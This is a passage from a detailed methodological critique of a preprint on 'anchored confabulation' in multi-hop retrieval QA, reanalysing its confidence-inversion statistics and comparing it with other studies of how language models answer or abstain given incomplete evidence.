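But the third supplied fact is the final answer, so even a model that couldn't link any two facts could copy it. Both of the explanations that Lathkar wants to separate therefore predict that the errors disappear. The old labels would also no longer apply, because they record which system did better when the model had to find the answer itself. Once the answer is in the prompt, there is little reason to expect confidence to predict those labels, whatever caused the inversion before.

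The condition with two facts is a better test of whether bridge facts matter, because the model has both bridge facts and needs only the last step. If missing bridge facts were the root cause, PHC should have dropped to chance. Under the lexical score it was 0.595, still significantly above 0.5. Under the UncertaintyDetector it was 0.492, which is what Lathkar's explanation predicts. The preprint relies mostly on the result with three facts, where the two scores agree.

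Even there, "eliminated" is too strong. The 95% interval around 0.536 runs from about 0.44 to 0.63, which includes the starting value of 0.613.

### Does the effect depend on retrieved passages?

Lathkar repeated the experiment without the passages, so that the model had only the question and the supplied facts.

| Supplied facts | PHC with passages | PHC without passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
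| 1 | 0.656 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.541 |

Without passages, one fact lowered PHC by 0.060. Lathkar concludes that anchoring requires both a confirmed fact and passages, because the passages seem to support the steps the model makes up. In the Billy Giles example, an article about Ireland and the euro might make "the euro" look well supported once the model has the fact about Belfast.

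This mechanism is plausible, but the numbers are again too noisy to establish it. The effect of one fact differs by 0.043 − (−0.060) = 0.103 depending on whether the model has the passages. This difference combines the uncertainty of four PHC values, so its standard error is about 0.09 if they are independent and about 0.06 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. In either case, the difference is not statistically significant. The labels also fit the answers without passages less well, because they are based on answers the model wrote with passages.

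In the earlier comparison without supplied facts, PHC was 0.575 without passages and 0.702 in the original run with them. Partly from this, Lathkar infers that confabulation from memory is the main cause of inversion and that retrieval amplifies it.

That comparison shows that partial evidence doesn't raise confidence in general. Retrieved passages that don't settle a question are partial evidence, and Sonnet sounded less confident when it had them. A supplied fact may work differently from a passage, since the prompt presents it as the answer to one of the steps.

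The size of the drop in confidence is also uncertain. The passages lowered average confidence by 0.27 on label-1 questions and 0.34 on label-0 questions using the original run, but by only 0.08 and 0.09 using the supplied-facts experiment. The condition with passages and no facts should have been the same in both.

PHC amplification shrinks in the same way, from 0.127 with the original run to 0.019 in the supplied-facts experiment. Much of the amplification may therefore come from the unexplained difference between the two runs rather than from the passages.

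### Agreement between repeated answers

In the sampled-agreement test with GPT-4o, one fact raised agreement mainly on label-1 questions. Lathkar calls this contrast with label-0 questions the "key mechanistic signature", but p-values of 0.069 in one group and 0.88 in the other don't show that the groups differ. The rises differ by 0.024, and the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.025 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

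Greater agreement could also mean that the model improved, since a model that has just learned how to reach the right answer should give it more consistently. The added agreement supports anchoring only if it is on wrong answers, but Lathkar used the same labels here instead of checking which answers were wrong.

A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three additional samples supported the original answer in two of a Sonnet model's eight errors and four of a DeepSeek model's nine. The examples include a wrong attribution about a boxer and a wrong historical origin for the ambulance. Agreement among three samples is a coarse measure, and it was the weakest confidence signal in that study. Lathkar's test would be much more informative with more samples, each marked for correctness.

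The choice of GPT-4o is another limitation, because the preprint has no plain version of the supplied-facts experiment for that model. It isn't clear that GPT-4o shows the effect the agreement test is supposed to explain.

### HotpotQA and medical questions

Lathkar also added evidence to 406 bridge questions from HotpotQA, where PHC started below 0.5. PHC fell from 0.444 to 0.405 with the relevant sentences from the first source document, then rose to 0.428 with those from both documents. Lathkar concludes that an extra fact amplifies confident confabulation only where inversion already exists.

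The fall of 0.039 on 406 HotpotQA questions is almost the same size as the rise of 0.043 on 160 MuSiQue questions. Lathkar calls the HotpotQA result "flat/reduced" and the MuSiQue result a spike. If a change of about 0.04 counts as flat on the larger sample, it should also count as flat on the smaller one.

Lathkar tests only for PHC values above 0.5. The paper marks the PHC of 0.405 as not significant, with a p-value of 0.9996, but a p-value that close to 1 means that almost every random shuffle of the labels produced a higher PHC than the real data did. Sonnet's answers to these questions therefore sounded less sure where the graph system did better, which is how confidence ordinarily works.

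The experiment changes too much at once to be a good control. Its questions have two hops instead of three and come from another dataset, and it adds whole sentences instead of short answers. Any of these differences could explain a different result. The same injection on MuSiQue's two-hop and four-hop questions is a closer comparison, and one fact produced no rise there either.

On the medical questions from MMLU, where the label did record wrong answers, Claude Haiku's PHC was close to 0.5. Lathkar interprets this as a sign that inversion is specific to retrieval, because these questions came with no passages to make a made-up chain look plausible. This is hard to reconcile with the MuSiQue experiments without passages, where Lathkar takes PHC values of 0.575 and 0.594 as evidence that models also confabulate from memory. A simpler explanation is that the MuSiQue labels don't track wrong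 answers very well, so PHC can be above 0.5 there without confident errors.

The marking in the medical test may have been unreliable, because Haiku got only about half of the questions right, which is low for a recent model on multiple-choice questions that many older models answer well. The test also supplied no intermediate facts, so it can't show how one fact affects a model's errors. It shows only that the broader pattern of higher confidence in wrong answers didn't appear in this setting.

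### An experiment that could settle it

Marking the saved answers would show whether confident errors went up or down in Lathkar's sample, but 160 questions may be too few to detect a small effect. MuSiQue's validation set has 760 three-hop questions, according to *ConRAG*, and using all of them would cut the standard errors by more than half. At a correlation of 0.5, a rise of 0.043 in PHC would then be about 2.1 standard errors instead of 1.0. Some of these questions have two branches instead of a single chain, so the experimenter should analyse the two shapes separately.

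The more important change is to count confident errors directly, using a prompt that lets the model decline to answer. The main result would be a comparison between the number of questions that get a confident wrong answer only when the model is given one fact and the number that get one only when it isn't.

Suppose that, when given one fact, the model makes new confident errors on 60 of the 760 questions and stops making them on 35. If the fact made no difference, the 95 changes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time, so this would be good evidence that one fact increases confident errors. The experimenter should also report how many new correct answers the fact produced.

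The experiment would need at least four conditions:

- **No supplied fact**, as the baseline.
- **One bridge fact**, which is the condition that should cause anchoring.
- **One true but irrelevant fact**, to check whether any extra statement in the prompt has the same effect.
- **Both bridge facts but not the final answer**, to check whether confident errors fall when only the last step is missing.

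The irrelevant fact matters because small prompt changes can affect how confident a model appears. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 solely because the prompt changed.

The evidence also has to be incomplete. Lathkar doesn't report checking whether the five retrieved passages already contained the missing steps. If they did, the model had all the evidence and failed to use it. Trivedi and colleagues also made unanswerable versions of MuSiQue questions by removing every paragraph that mentions a particular bridge entity, and using these would avoid this problem. The answerable version still provides the correct answer, so an experimenter could tell whether a model had filled the gap correctly from memory.

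Finally, repeating the experiment with invented facts would test whether memory is responsible. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses questions of two to six hops about made-up names, and its prompts contain all the necessary facts plus some distracting ones. It has a different purpose, but an experimenter could reuse the format and leave out one fact. A model can't remember anything about a place that doesn't exist, so it would have to guess or decline. If one supplied fact increased confident errors about real places but not invented ones, that would support Lathkar's explanation that the model completes the chain from memory. If it increased them equally for both, the supplied fact would be making the model more willing to guess, and memory would explain little of the effect.

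## What do other experiments with incomplete evidence show?

Other experiments show clearly that language models often answer without enough evidence. They are less clear on whether partial evidence is worse than none, partly because "none" can mean either irrelevant passages or no passages at all. Most models answer more often with a partial clue than with irrelevant passages, and some of the extra answers are wrong. Compared with no passages, insufficient passages made one older model much more error-prone, while partial clues made some other models more cautious.

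### Answering without enough evidence

To test whether models answer too readily, researchers first have to decide how much evidence is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so you can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be the one in Texas. It would be sufficient if the text added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. A chain of up to four facts also counts, as long as every link is in the text. For the Billy Giles question, passages that mention only his death in Belfast would be insufficient, even though many readers could supply the rest.

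Human experts used this definition to label 115 pairs of questions and passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. The researchers then compared how five models from 2024 answered the 63 questions with sufficient passages and the 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
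| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

When given insufficient passages, every model declined at least half of the questions, and all but GPT-4o got most of their answers wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 of the 52 questions and got 21 wrong, while GPT-4o got 12 right and 8 wrong. All five models are now several generations old, so these figures are only of historical interest.

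Joren and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro label three larger sets of questions: 500 from MuSiQue, 500 from HotpotQA and 452 from FreshQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers can change over time. It judged the passages sufficient for about 45% of the questions from MuSiQue, 44% from HotpotQA and 77% from FreshQA. The table shows how often four models answered the multi-hop questions correctly.

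| Model | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

The larger models did surprisingly well with supposedly insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues think this is mostly because the models had already learned many of the answers. In other cases, the passages supplied facts that a model lacked. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model can answer if it recalls who played whom in the series. Anchored confabulation would involve the same process,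 except that the recalled fact would be wrong.

Some of the labels may also be mistaken. MuSiQue's answerable questions come with the paragraphs that their chains were built from, so it's odd that Gemini labeled the passages insufficient for more than half. The 115 pairs used to check Gemini's labels came from other benchmarks, so its 93% accuracy may not hold for MuSiQue. If some of the "insufficient" passages contained the whole chain, the models' success with them would be much less surprising.

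Removing a necessary fact on purpose largely avoids this problem. *NeoQA* (2025) does this with questions about generated news events, which a model can't remember from training. One model answered 88% of its multi-hop questions correctly when it had the evidence. When the evidence was insufficient and the correct response was to decline, the model's score fell to 25.3%.

A model can fill a gap even when it has nothing relevant in memory, which matters for Lathkar's explanation. It may instead use clues in the wording. When the researchers turned some of the questions into four-option multiple choice and withheld all the evidence, accuracy on the multi-hop questions was still 53.6%, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

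*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) removes the document for the first hop from questions with two to four hops. The researchers also asked each first-hop question separately to check whether the model already knew the missing fact. When it didn't, accuracy generally fell. But on four-hop questions, fine-tuned models (models given further training for a task) became more accurate without the document. Part of the chain was missing, so they must have been using shortcuts or guessing. Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, though, so the result can't show how many confident errors the removal caused.

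How often a model declines also varies with the kind of question. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models were almost perfect at declining questions in one set of "known unknowns" but almost never declined on MediQ, a medical benchmark. A model that declines obviously unanswerable questions may still answer a question that is missing only one link. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) similarly found that models seldom recognised unanswerable questions without a hint in the prompt.

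### Can a system learn when to decline?

Withholding every answer for which the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, including more than 60% of GPT-4o's responses to the MuSiQue questions in that group. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. They use a logistic regression, a simple formula for weighing the two signals, to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system declines to answer when the risk is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right.

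They compared this with using the model's confidence alone, with the same number of questions answered. On HotpotQA, the extra signal raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 10% when the system answered only the questions it rated safest. It raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma was wrong so often there that its own confidence already captured most of what could be predicted. The method for judging sufficiency may also have contributed. To save computation, a smaller model reads the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels them all sufficient if any one chunk is. A MuSiQue question can need facts from two chunks, so this method could label complete evidence insufficient.

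Training the model itself to decline was harder. Joren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 20% of them. On MuSiQue, this made Mistral decline less often, from 11.8% of the questions to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, had more success with a different kind of training data. They took 2,400 questions, 800 each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and built four contexts for each one. For the Billy Giles question, the contexts might look like this:

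| Context | What it contains | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | Little or no support | An article on British banknotes | Decline |
| c1 | Partial support, with a necessary fact missing | Giles died in Belfast | Decline |
| c2 | Just enough support | Belfast is in Northern Ireland, which uses the pound sterling | Answer |
| c3 | Enough support, plus extra text | A second article on Belfast | Answer |

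Each context from c2 on contains the evidence needed to answer, so c2 in the example also includes the fact about Giles's death. The sufficiency boundary is the point between c1 and c2 where the model should switch from declining to answering.

The training method uses a score for how strongly the model favours answering:

score = log(probability of the correct answer's opening tokens) − log(probability of declining)

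A positive score means the model favours the correct answer over declining. Training pushes the score below zero at c0 and c1 and above zero at c2. It adds a penalty if the change at the boundary isn't clear enough, and another if the score drops when the model gets the extra text in c3. A final penalty discourages the model from declining ordinary answerable questions.

Sato and colleagues compared this boundary training with three other ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last column below shows results on a separate set of unanswerable questions derived from MuSiQue.

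| Training | Declined at c0 and c1 | Favoured the answer at c2 | Switched at the right point | Unsupported answers to unanswerable MuSiQue questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only examples with answers | 0% | 100% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Refusal taught for whole questions | 90.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| Refusal taught at the level of tokens | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% | 5.2% |
| Boundary training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 4.2% |

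Most of the improvement seems to come from including many examples where the model should decline to answer. These made up half of the chain data, compared with a fifth of the data in Joren and colleagues' unsuccessful attempt, although the two experiments also differ in other ways. The advantage of boundary training over the token-level method is small and comes from a single training run.

Caution also hurt performance on ordinary answerable questions. The model with boundary training declined to answer 23.4% of them, and its average F1 was 0.584, compared with 0.660 for the model trained only to answer.

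All four versions had extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how an ordinary model behaves. The version in the first row always gave an answer, as expected after training on examples that always had one.

### Is partial evidence worse than no passages?

The results from *NeoQA*, *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, and Slobodkin and colleagues don't show whether a model would have made fewer errors with even less evidence.

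Incomplete evidence might lead models to answer wrongly more often than no evidence does. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025), by Rashtchian and Juan of the *Sufficient Context* team, reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient passages.

These percentages cover different sets of questions. The first is for all questions, while the second is only for those with insufficient passages, which may be harder. But this can't explain the whole rise. Gemma got 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions right with insufficient passages, so an error rate of 66.1% must come from MuSiQue or FreshQA. Even if all of Gemma's errors without passages were on the questions that later had insufficient ones, its error rate on those questions would have been at most:

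- 10.2% / 0.554 = 18% on MuSiQue, where 55.4% of the questions had insufficient passages
- 10.2% / 0.226 = 45% on FreshQA, where 22.6% did

Gemma therefore made more errors with insufficient passages than with none on both benchmarks. It is less clear that the missing facts caused the additional errors, because even with sufficient passages, Gemma answered only 23.3% of the MuSiQue questions and 27.5% of the FreshQA questions correctly. It may have had trouble with long passages in general.

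The instructions may also have contributed to the rise. When Joren and colleagues supplied passages, they asked for an "accurate and concise answer" and didn't mention declining. If they invited Gemma to say "I don't know" in the prompt without passages, the change in instructions would explain some of the rise.

This problem doesn't affect the results for Llama and Mistral, because their prompts invited "I don't know" both with and without passages. The figures below are for the models before any extra training.

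| Model and benchmark | Wrong, no passages | Wrong, with passages | Error rate among answers, no passages | Error rate among answers, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 20.8% | 26.8% | 88% | 58% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 24.2% | 22.8% | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 63.6% | 59.4% | 91% | 67% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 60.4% | 44.2% | 65% | 49% |

Passages increased the number of wrong answers only for Llama on MuSiQue. Llama gave 30 more wrong answers out of 500 but also 84 more right ones, so its answers became more trustworthy overall. However, these results combine sufficient and insufficient passages, and the sufficient ones could be hiding a harmful effect of the insufficient ones.

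The same problem affects another result from *Sufficient Context*. Adding passages cut the share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer from 84.1% to 52%, and cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's share from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But these figures appear to come from FreshQA, where most of the passages were sufficient, so a large drop is mostly desirable.

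*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) found that partial evidence can make models more cautious than no evidence. The models answered questions such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats, choosing between five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". The dataset's answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a page about the drug might mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose "Not enough information to tell" 14.7 percentage points more often with a page that named only the broader family than with no page.

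In a second test, on which species eat, parasitise or pollinate which others, the models declined to answer 2.3 points less often with a partial page than with no page. This small drop is the study's only sign that partial pages can make models more likely to answer than no pages. A partial page can still lead a model to a wrong answer on an individual question. One model gave the right answer for lovastatin without a page, but chose a related disease after reading a page that mentioned only hyperlipidemia.

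### Is partial evidence worse than irrelevant evidence?

Comparing partial evidence with irrelevant passages is closer to Lathkar's main experiment, in which the model had five passages whether or not it was given a fact. It also separates the effect of a clue from the effect of having something to read, since a passage can make a model more cautious simply because it doesn't contain the answer.

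Rayeed and colleagues found this kind of caution. When given uninformative pages, which were about the drug but mentioned neither the disease nor its family, the models declined to answer 28.5 points more often than with no page. With partial pages, they declined 14.7 points more often than with no page. Partial pages therefore reduced declining by 13.8 points relative to uninformative ones (95% interval 7.5 to 20.3). Wrong answers rose by 7.7 points and right answers by 6.1, although the rise in right answers could be due to chance.

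The two kinds of page were about different facts, so some of this gap could come from differences between the questions. To rule that out, the researchers took 130 questions whose page named the exact disease and made two versions of each page. In one, they replaced the disease's name with that of its disease family, and in the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease.

| Effect of keeping the family name instead of deleting the sentence | Diseases (130 questions) | Species (255 questions) |
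|---|---|---|
| Declined | −17.4 points | −27.7 points |
| Wrong answers | +5.1 points | +6.7 points |
| Right answers | +12.3 points | +21.0 points |

The last row follows from the other two, because every response is right, wrong or declined. These results are the best evidence so far that a true but incomplete clue can make a model answer wrongly when it would otherwise have declined. The 95% interval for the rise in wrong answers about diseases runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points, so the effect may be small. Right answers increased more than twice as much as wrong ones, so the clue helped more often than it harmed.

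The wrong answers also tended to be confident. With partial pages, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave their wrong choices an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99. This is the probability of one option out of six, not a measure of how confident a written answer sounds.

This only partly resembles anchored confabulation, because a disease family is a vaguer version of the answer rather than an earlier link in a chain. The multiple-choice format may also have encouraged false precision. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a partial page, and between 17.5% and 45.0% of the answers named the family, which is too broad but not false. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes that earlier tests of insufficient evidence score one answer per question, although a good response may be to answer one part and decline another.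 For the Giles question, a model could reply that he died in Belfast but that the passages don't give the currency.

Sato and colleagues built four contexts that match Lathkar's claim much more closely. Going from c0 to c1 gives the model part of a real multi-hop chain but leaves the question unanswerable. If anchoring is real, wrong answers should rise at this step and fall at c2. But Sato and colleagues report a single rate of declining to answer for c0 and c1 combined, and only for models with extra training. They write that partial evidence can make an unsupported answer look plausible, but their results don't show whether it does so more than irrelevant evidence.

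In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested neutral and partial evidence separately on multi-hop questions. The neutral passages were probably on topic but came from documents that weren't evidence for the answer. The partial passages included real evidence but not the answer. Both were about as long as the complete evidence, so a difference in results between them shouldn't be due to length.

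| Model | Gave an answer: neutral passages | Gave an answer: partial evidence | Declined: neutral passages | Declined: partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1% | 63.1% | 41.8% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 41.8% | 57.0% | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| gpt-oss | 67.0% | 77.8% | 31.9% | 21.2% |
| Nemotron 3 | 98.6% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some responses failed or gave no single answer. Three of the four models answered considerably more often with partial evidence, while Nemotron answered nearly everything in both cases. These models are newer than those in *Sufficient Context*, so answering from incomplete evidence is a weakness of newer systems too.

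Anchored confabulation predicts this pattern in models' willingness to answer, but some of the answers in the table are correct. Partial evidence can help a model work out the right answer even if the passages don't state it.

The comparison is complicated because Pagadala and colleagues also wanted to know whether models correct their earlier mistakes, so they used only questions that a model had already got wrong without evidence. In about three-quarters of the responses in the table, the prompt also included that wrong answer as a hint, for example as an earlier guess by the assistant.

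Partial evidence made the models less likely to repeat the hint. When the hint was confident, they repeated it in 81.8% of answers with neutral passages and 53.2% with partial evidence. Some of the answers that didn't repeat the hint may have been right and some may have been new mistakes, so these figures don't show whether errors rose or fell overall.

The remaining quarter of the responses, which were given without hints, would be a much better test of Lathkar's claim. Pagadala and colleagues had a second model label the responses as correct, wrong or declined, so comparing how often models answered wrongly with neutral and with partial evidence would need no new experiment. The data cover about 1,600 model-question pairs, compared with 160 questions in Lathkar's experiment. The models had answered all of these questions wrongly from memory, which makes the questions a good place to look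 for confabulation but also means that any rise in errors would probably be larger than on ordinary questions.

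## Does it depend on the number of hops or the type of question?

In the preprint's main results, PHC was significantly above 0.5 on three- and four-hop questions and on one set of comparison questions, but not on one-hop questions or two-hop bridge questions. The pattern is hard to interpret because a second set of answers to the same questions gave a different ranking. Questions with more hops also differ in other ways that could affect PHC.

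### Results without supplied facts

These figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five retrieved passages, using the UncertaintyDetector.

| Benchmark | Type | Hops | Questions | PHC | p-value for PHC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Factual | 1 | 500 | 0.526 | 0.147 |
| HotpotQA | Bridge | 2 | 406 | 0.448 | 0.968 |
| HotpotQA | Comparison | 2 | 94 | 0.686 | 0.001 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bridge | 2 | 255 | 0.455 | 0.897 |
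| MuSiQue | Bridge | 2 | 264 | 0.528 | 0.229 |
| MuSiQue | Bridge | 3 | 160 | 0.702 | < 0.001 |
| MuSiQue | Bridge | 4 | 76 | 0.634 | 0.025 |

Another table in the preprint lists different values, 0.423 for Natural Questions and 0.497 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, with no explanation for the discrepancy. Neither benchmark shows inversion with either set of values.

All the three-hop results come from MuSiQue, so any difference between them and the results from HotpotQA or Natural Questions could come from the benchmark, the number of hops, or both. Within MuSiQue, the rise from two hops to three is about 3.2 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The fall from three hops to four is only about 0.9 standard errors, partly because there are 76 four-hop questions. The table therefore supports a difference between two hops and three, but not a peak at three.

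Lathkar also calculated how much information confidence gives about the escalation label. It was 0.018 bits at two hops, 0.123 at three and 0.124 at four. These figures don't show a peak either. Simple estimates of this kind tend to be too high in small samples, so the four-hop figure may be inflated.

The confident-error rate gives better support for a peak at three hops. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.6 was 32.8% at two hops, 48.4% at three and 30.3% at four. The preprint doesn't report how many answers were counted as wrong, but even if they were only the answers to label-1 questions, the three-hop rate would be more than two standard errors above each of the others.

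That rate depends heavily on the cutoff, though. In the run behind these figures, the average confidence on three-hop questions was about 0.58, just below the cutoff of 0.6. In the supplied-facts experiment, the same detector's average was about 0.79 before any facts were added. Most of those answers were probably above 0.6, so the confident-error rate could have been much higher for the same questions. The preprint doesn't report that rate.

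### Why would three hops be the worst case?

Lathkar argues that models are most likely to confabulate on three-hop questions. On a two-hop question, the passages often contain the whole chain, or the model can complete it from memory. Otherwise, it hedges. On a three-hop question, the passages tend to cover both ends of the chain but not the middle, and the model has learned enough related facts to invent a plausible link. A four-hop chain has too many gaps to fill confidently, so the model hedges again.

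This account fits the first set of answers but not the second. In the supplied-facts experiments, PHC before any facts were supplied was 0.682 at two hops, 0.613 at three and 0.672 at four. Three-hop questions had the lowest value instead of the highest, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The two-hop result changed the most, from no clear inversion (0.528) to a strong one (0.682) on the same number of MuSiQue questions. The 0.682 result uses the lexical score, which may explain part of the change. Rescoring made little difference to the three-hop baseline, but the preprint doesn't report rescored results for two or four hops.

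Lathkar uses both two-hop figures to support the theory. Lathkar cites the lower one as evidence that two-hop questions don't cause strong inversion, but elsewhere calls the higher one "already saturated" to explain why an extra fact doesn't raise it. These explanations are incompatible, because inversion at two hops can't be both weak and at its maximum. A PHC of 0.682 also isn't a ceiling, since the measure can go up to 1 and reached 0.702 on three-hop questions.

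### Comparison questions

Lathkar proposes that comparison questions produce confident errors in a second way. A model asked whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams has to compare two facts. The passages may describe each player without comparing them, so the model relies on a general impression and states it confidently.

The main evidence comes from HotpotQA, where PHC was 0.686 on comparison questions and 0.448 on bridge questions. Both groups used the same model and document collection, so these can't explain the difference. But the two types also differ in the typical form of their answers, which affects both the confidence score and F1.

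Lathkar tried to test this route by supplying facts about one of the two things being compared, then about both. The test failed because the inversion it was supposed to change was absent even without supplied facts. PHC was between 0.42 and 0.43 in all three conditions.

The experiment used the lexical score, which doesn't include entity coverage, the share of the question's entities that the answer mentions. Lathkar attributes the original inversion mainly to this part of the UncertaintyDetector. According to the preprint, a model that commits to one entity gets a high confidence score. But under the preprint's definition, mentioning only one of two entities should lower the score.

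Entity coverage could produce the inversion in a different way. Suppose the plain system answers, "Michael Jordan played for more teams than Kobe Bryant." This is correct, names both players and has no hedges, so it should get a high confidence score. But the reference answer is just "Michael Jordan", so only two of the nine words match and F1 is 4/11, or 0.36. If the graph system answers "Michael Jordan", its F1 is 1 and the label is 1. A set of answers like this would push PHC above 0.5 without any confident errors.

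The plain system's average F1 was lower on HotpotQA's comparison questions (0.277) than on its bridge questions (0.419). That fits this explanation, but the model may simply have made more mistakes on comparison questions. Someone would have to read the 94 answers to find out.

The inversion also didn't appear on 2WikiMultiHopQA's comparison questions, where PHC was 0.489. There were only 45 of them, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.66, and a moderate inversion is still possible. Lathkar acknowledges that the evidence for this route is "observational only". It also comes from one benchmark and one of the two confidence scores.

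### The repeat on new questions

On the 200 questions from MuSiQue's training portion, PHC was 0.531, compared with 0.702 on the original 160. Lathkar calls this a "weak positive replication" because the value is above 0.5. But if there were no inversion, about half of repeats would be above 0.5 by chance.

On the new questions, the plain system's average F1 was only 0.019. The preprint blames very short reference answers, such as "635" and "one-third".

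These are a plausible cause of noisy labels, but the original sample may have had a similar problem. The plain system's average F1 was just 0.083 across all 500 original MuSiQue questions. The table comparing the two samples gives 0.195 for the original three-hop questions, but that is also the plain system's average across all four benchmarks, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, the two- and four-hop questions must have averaged only about 0.03, which would make the three-hop questions by far the easiest.

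The document collection could be another cause. Lathkar searched the same 6,958 documents for both samples and doesn't mention adding any for the new questions. If the collection was made for the original questions, it may have lacked much of the evidence for the new ones. The repeat would then be a poor test of a theory about partly relevant passages, but the theory still wouldn't have passed a test on new questions.

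The fall from 0.702 to 0.531 is about 2.9 standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. The gap between 0.531 and the supplied-facts baseline of 0.613 is only about 1.3 standard errors. The repeat is therefore consistent with the weaker inversion in that experiment, and 0.702 looks more like the outlier.

The explanation about answer length would be easy to test. If short reference answers hide the inversion, PHC should also be close to 0.5 on the original questions with short answers.

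### The "Anchoring Threshold Law"

Lathkar proposes a formula for how many facts it takes to trigger confident confabulation on a question with *n* hops:

k*(n) = ⌊n/3⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, so the formula gives 0 for two hops, 1 for three, four or five, and 2 for six. PHC should peak when the model has that many facts. To test this, Lathkar repeated the supplied-facts experiment on MuSiQue's two-hop and four-hop questions.

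| Hops | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.587 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.656 | 0.486 | 0.533 |

The preprint advertises four confirmed predictions, but the results don't support that count:

- **Two hops:** The formula predicts no rise after the first fact, and there was none. But it also implies that two-hop questions need no supplied facts to trigger confident confabulation, so they should show inversion from the start. They did in this experiment, but not in the main results for any of the three benchmarks.
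- **Three hops:** PHC rose with one fact, but by no more than chance could explain. Lathkar also presents the formula as an explanation of this rise, so the rise can't be independent evidence for it.
- **Four hops:** The formula predicts a rise with one fact, which should be smaller than at three hops. PHC fell from 0.672 to 0.649. The preprint counts this as a confirmed "weaker spike" in one place and calls it "flat" in another.
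- **Six hops:** The formula predicts a peak at two facts, but nobody has tested this.

PHC fell in the four-hop result, so the result doesn't confirm even a weak rise. But a small rise is still possible, because the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.15 to 0.10 if the two PHC values have a correlation of 0.5.

Other formulas, such as n − 2, fit just as well. Both formulas give 0 for two hops and 1 for three. For four hops, n − 2 gives 2 instead of 1, but PHC was nearly the same with two facts (0.656) as with one (0.649), so the data can't separate them. At six hops, n − 2 would predict a peak at four facts, and Lathkar's formula would predict one at two. Lathkar also lets the threshold vary between models, to account for a later peak in Claude Haiku, which makes the formula harder to refute.

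The rest of the table only partly supports the underlying theory. On two-hop questions, the second supplied fact is the final answer, yet PHC was significantly above 0.5. Missing facts can't explain this, because the model had both facts. Something else must connect the wording of these answers to the labels.

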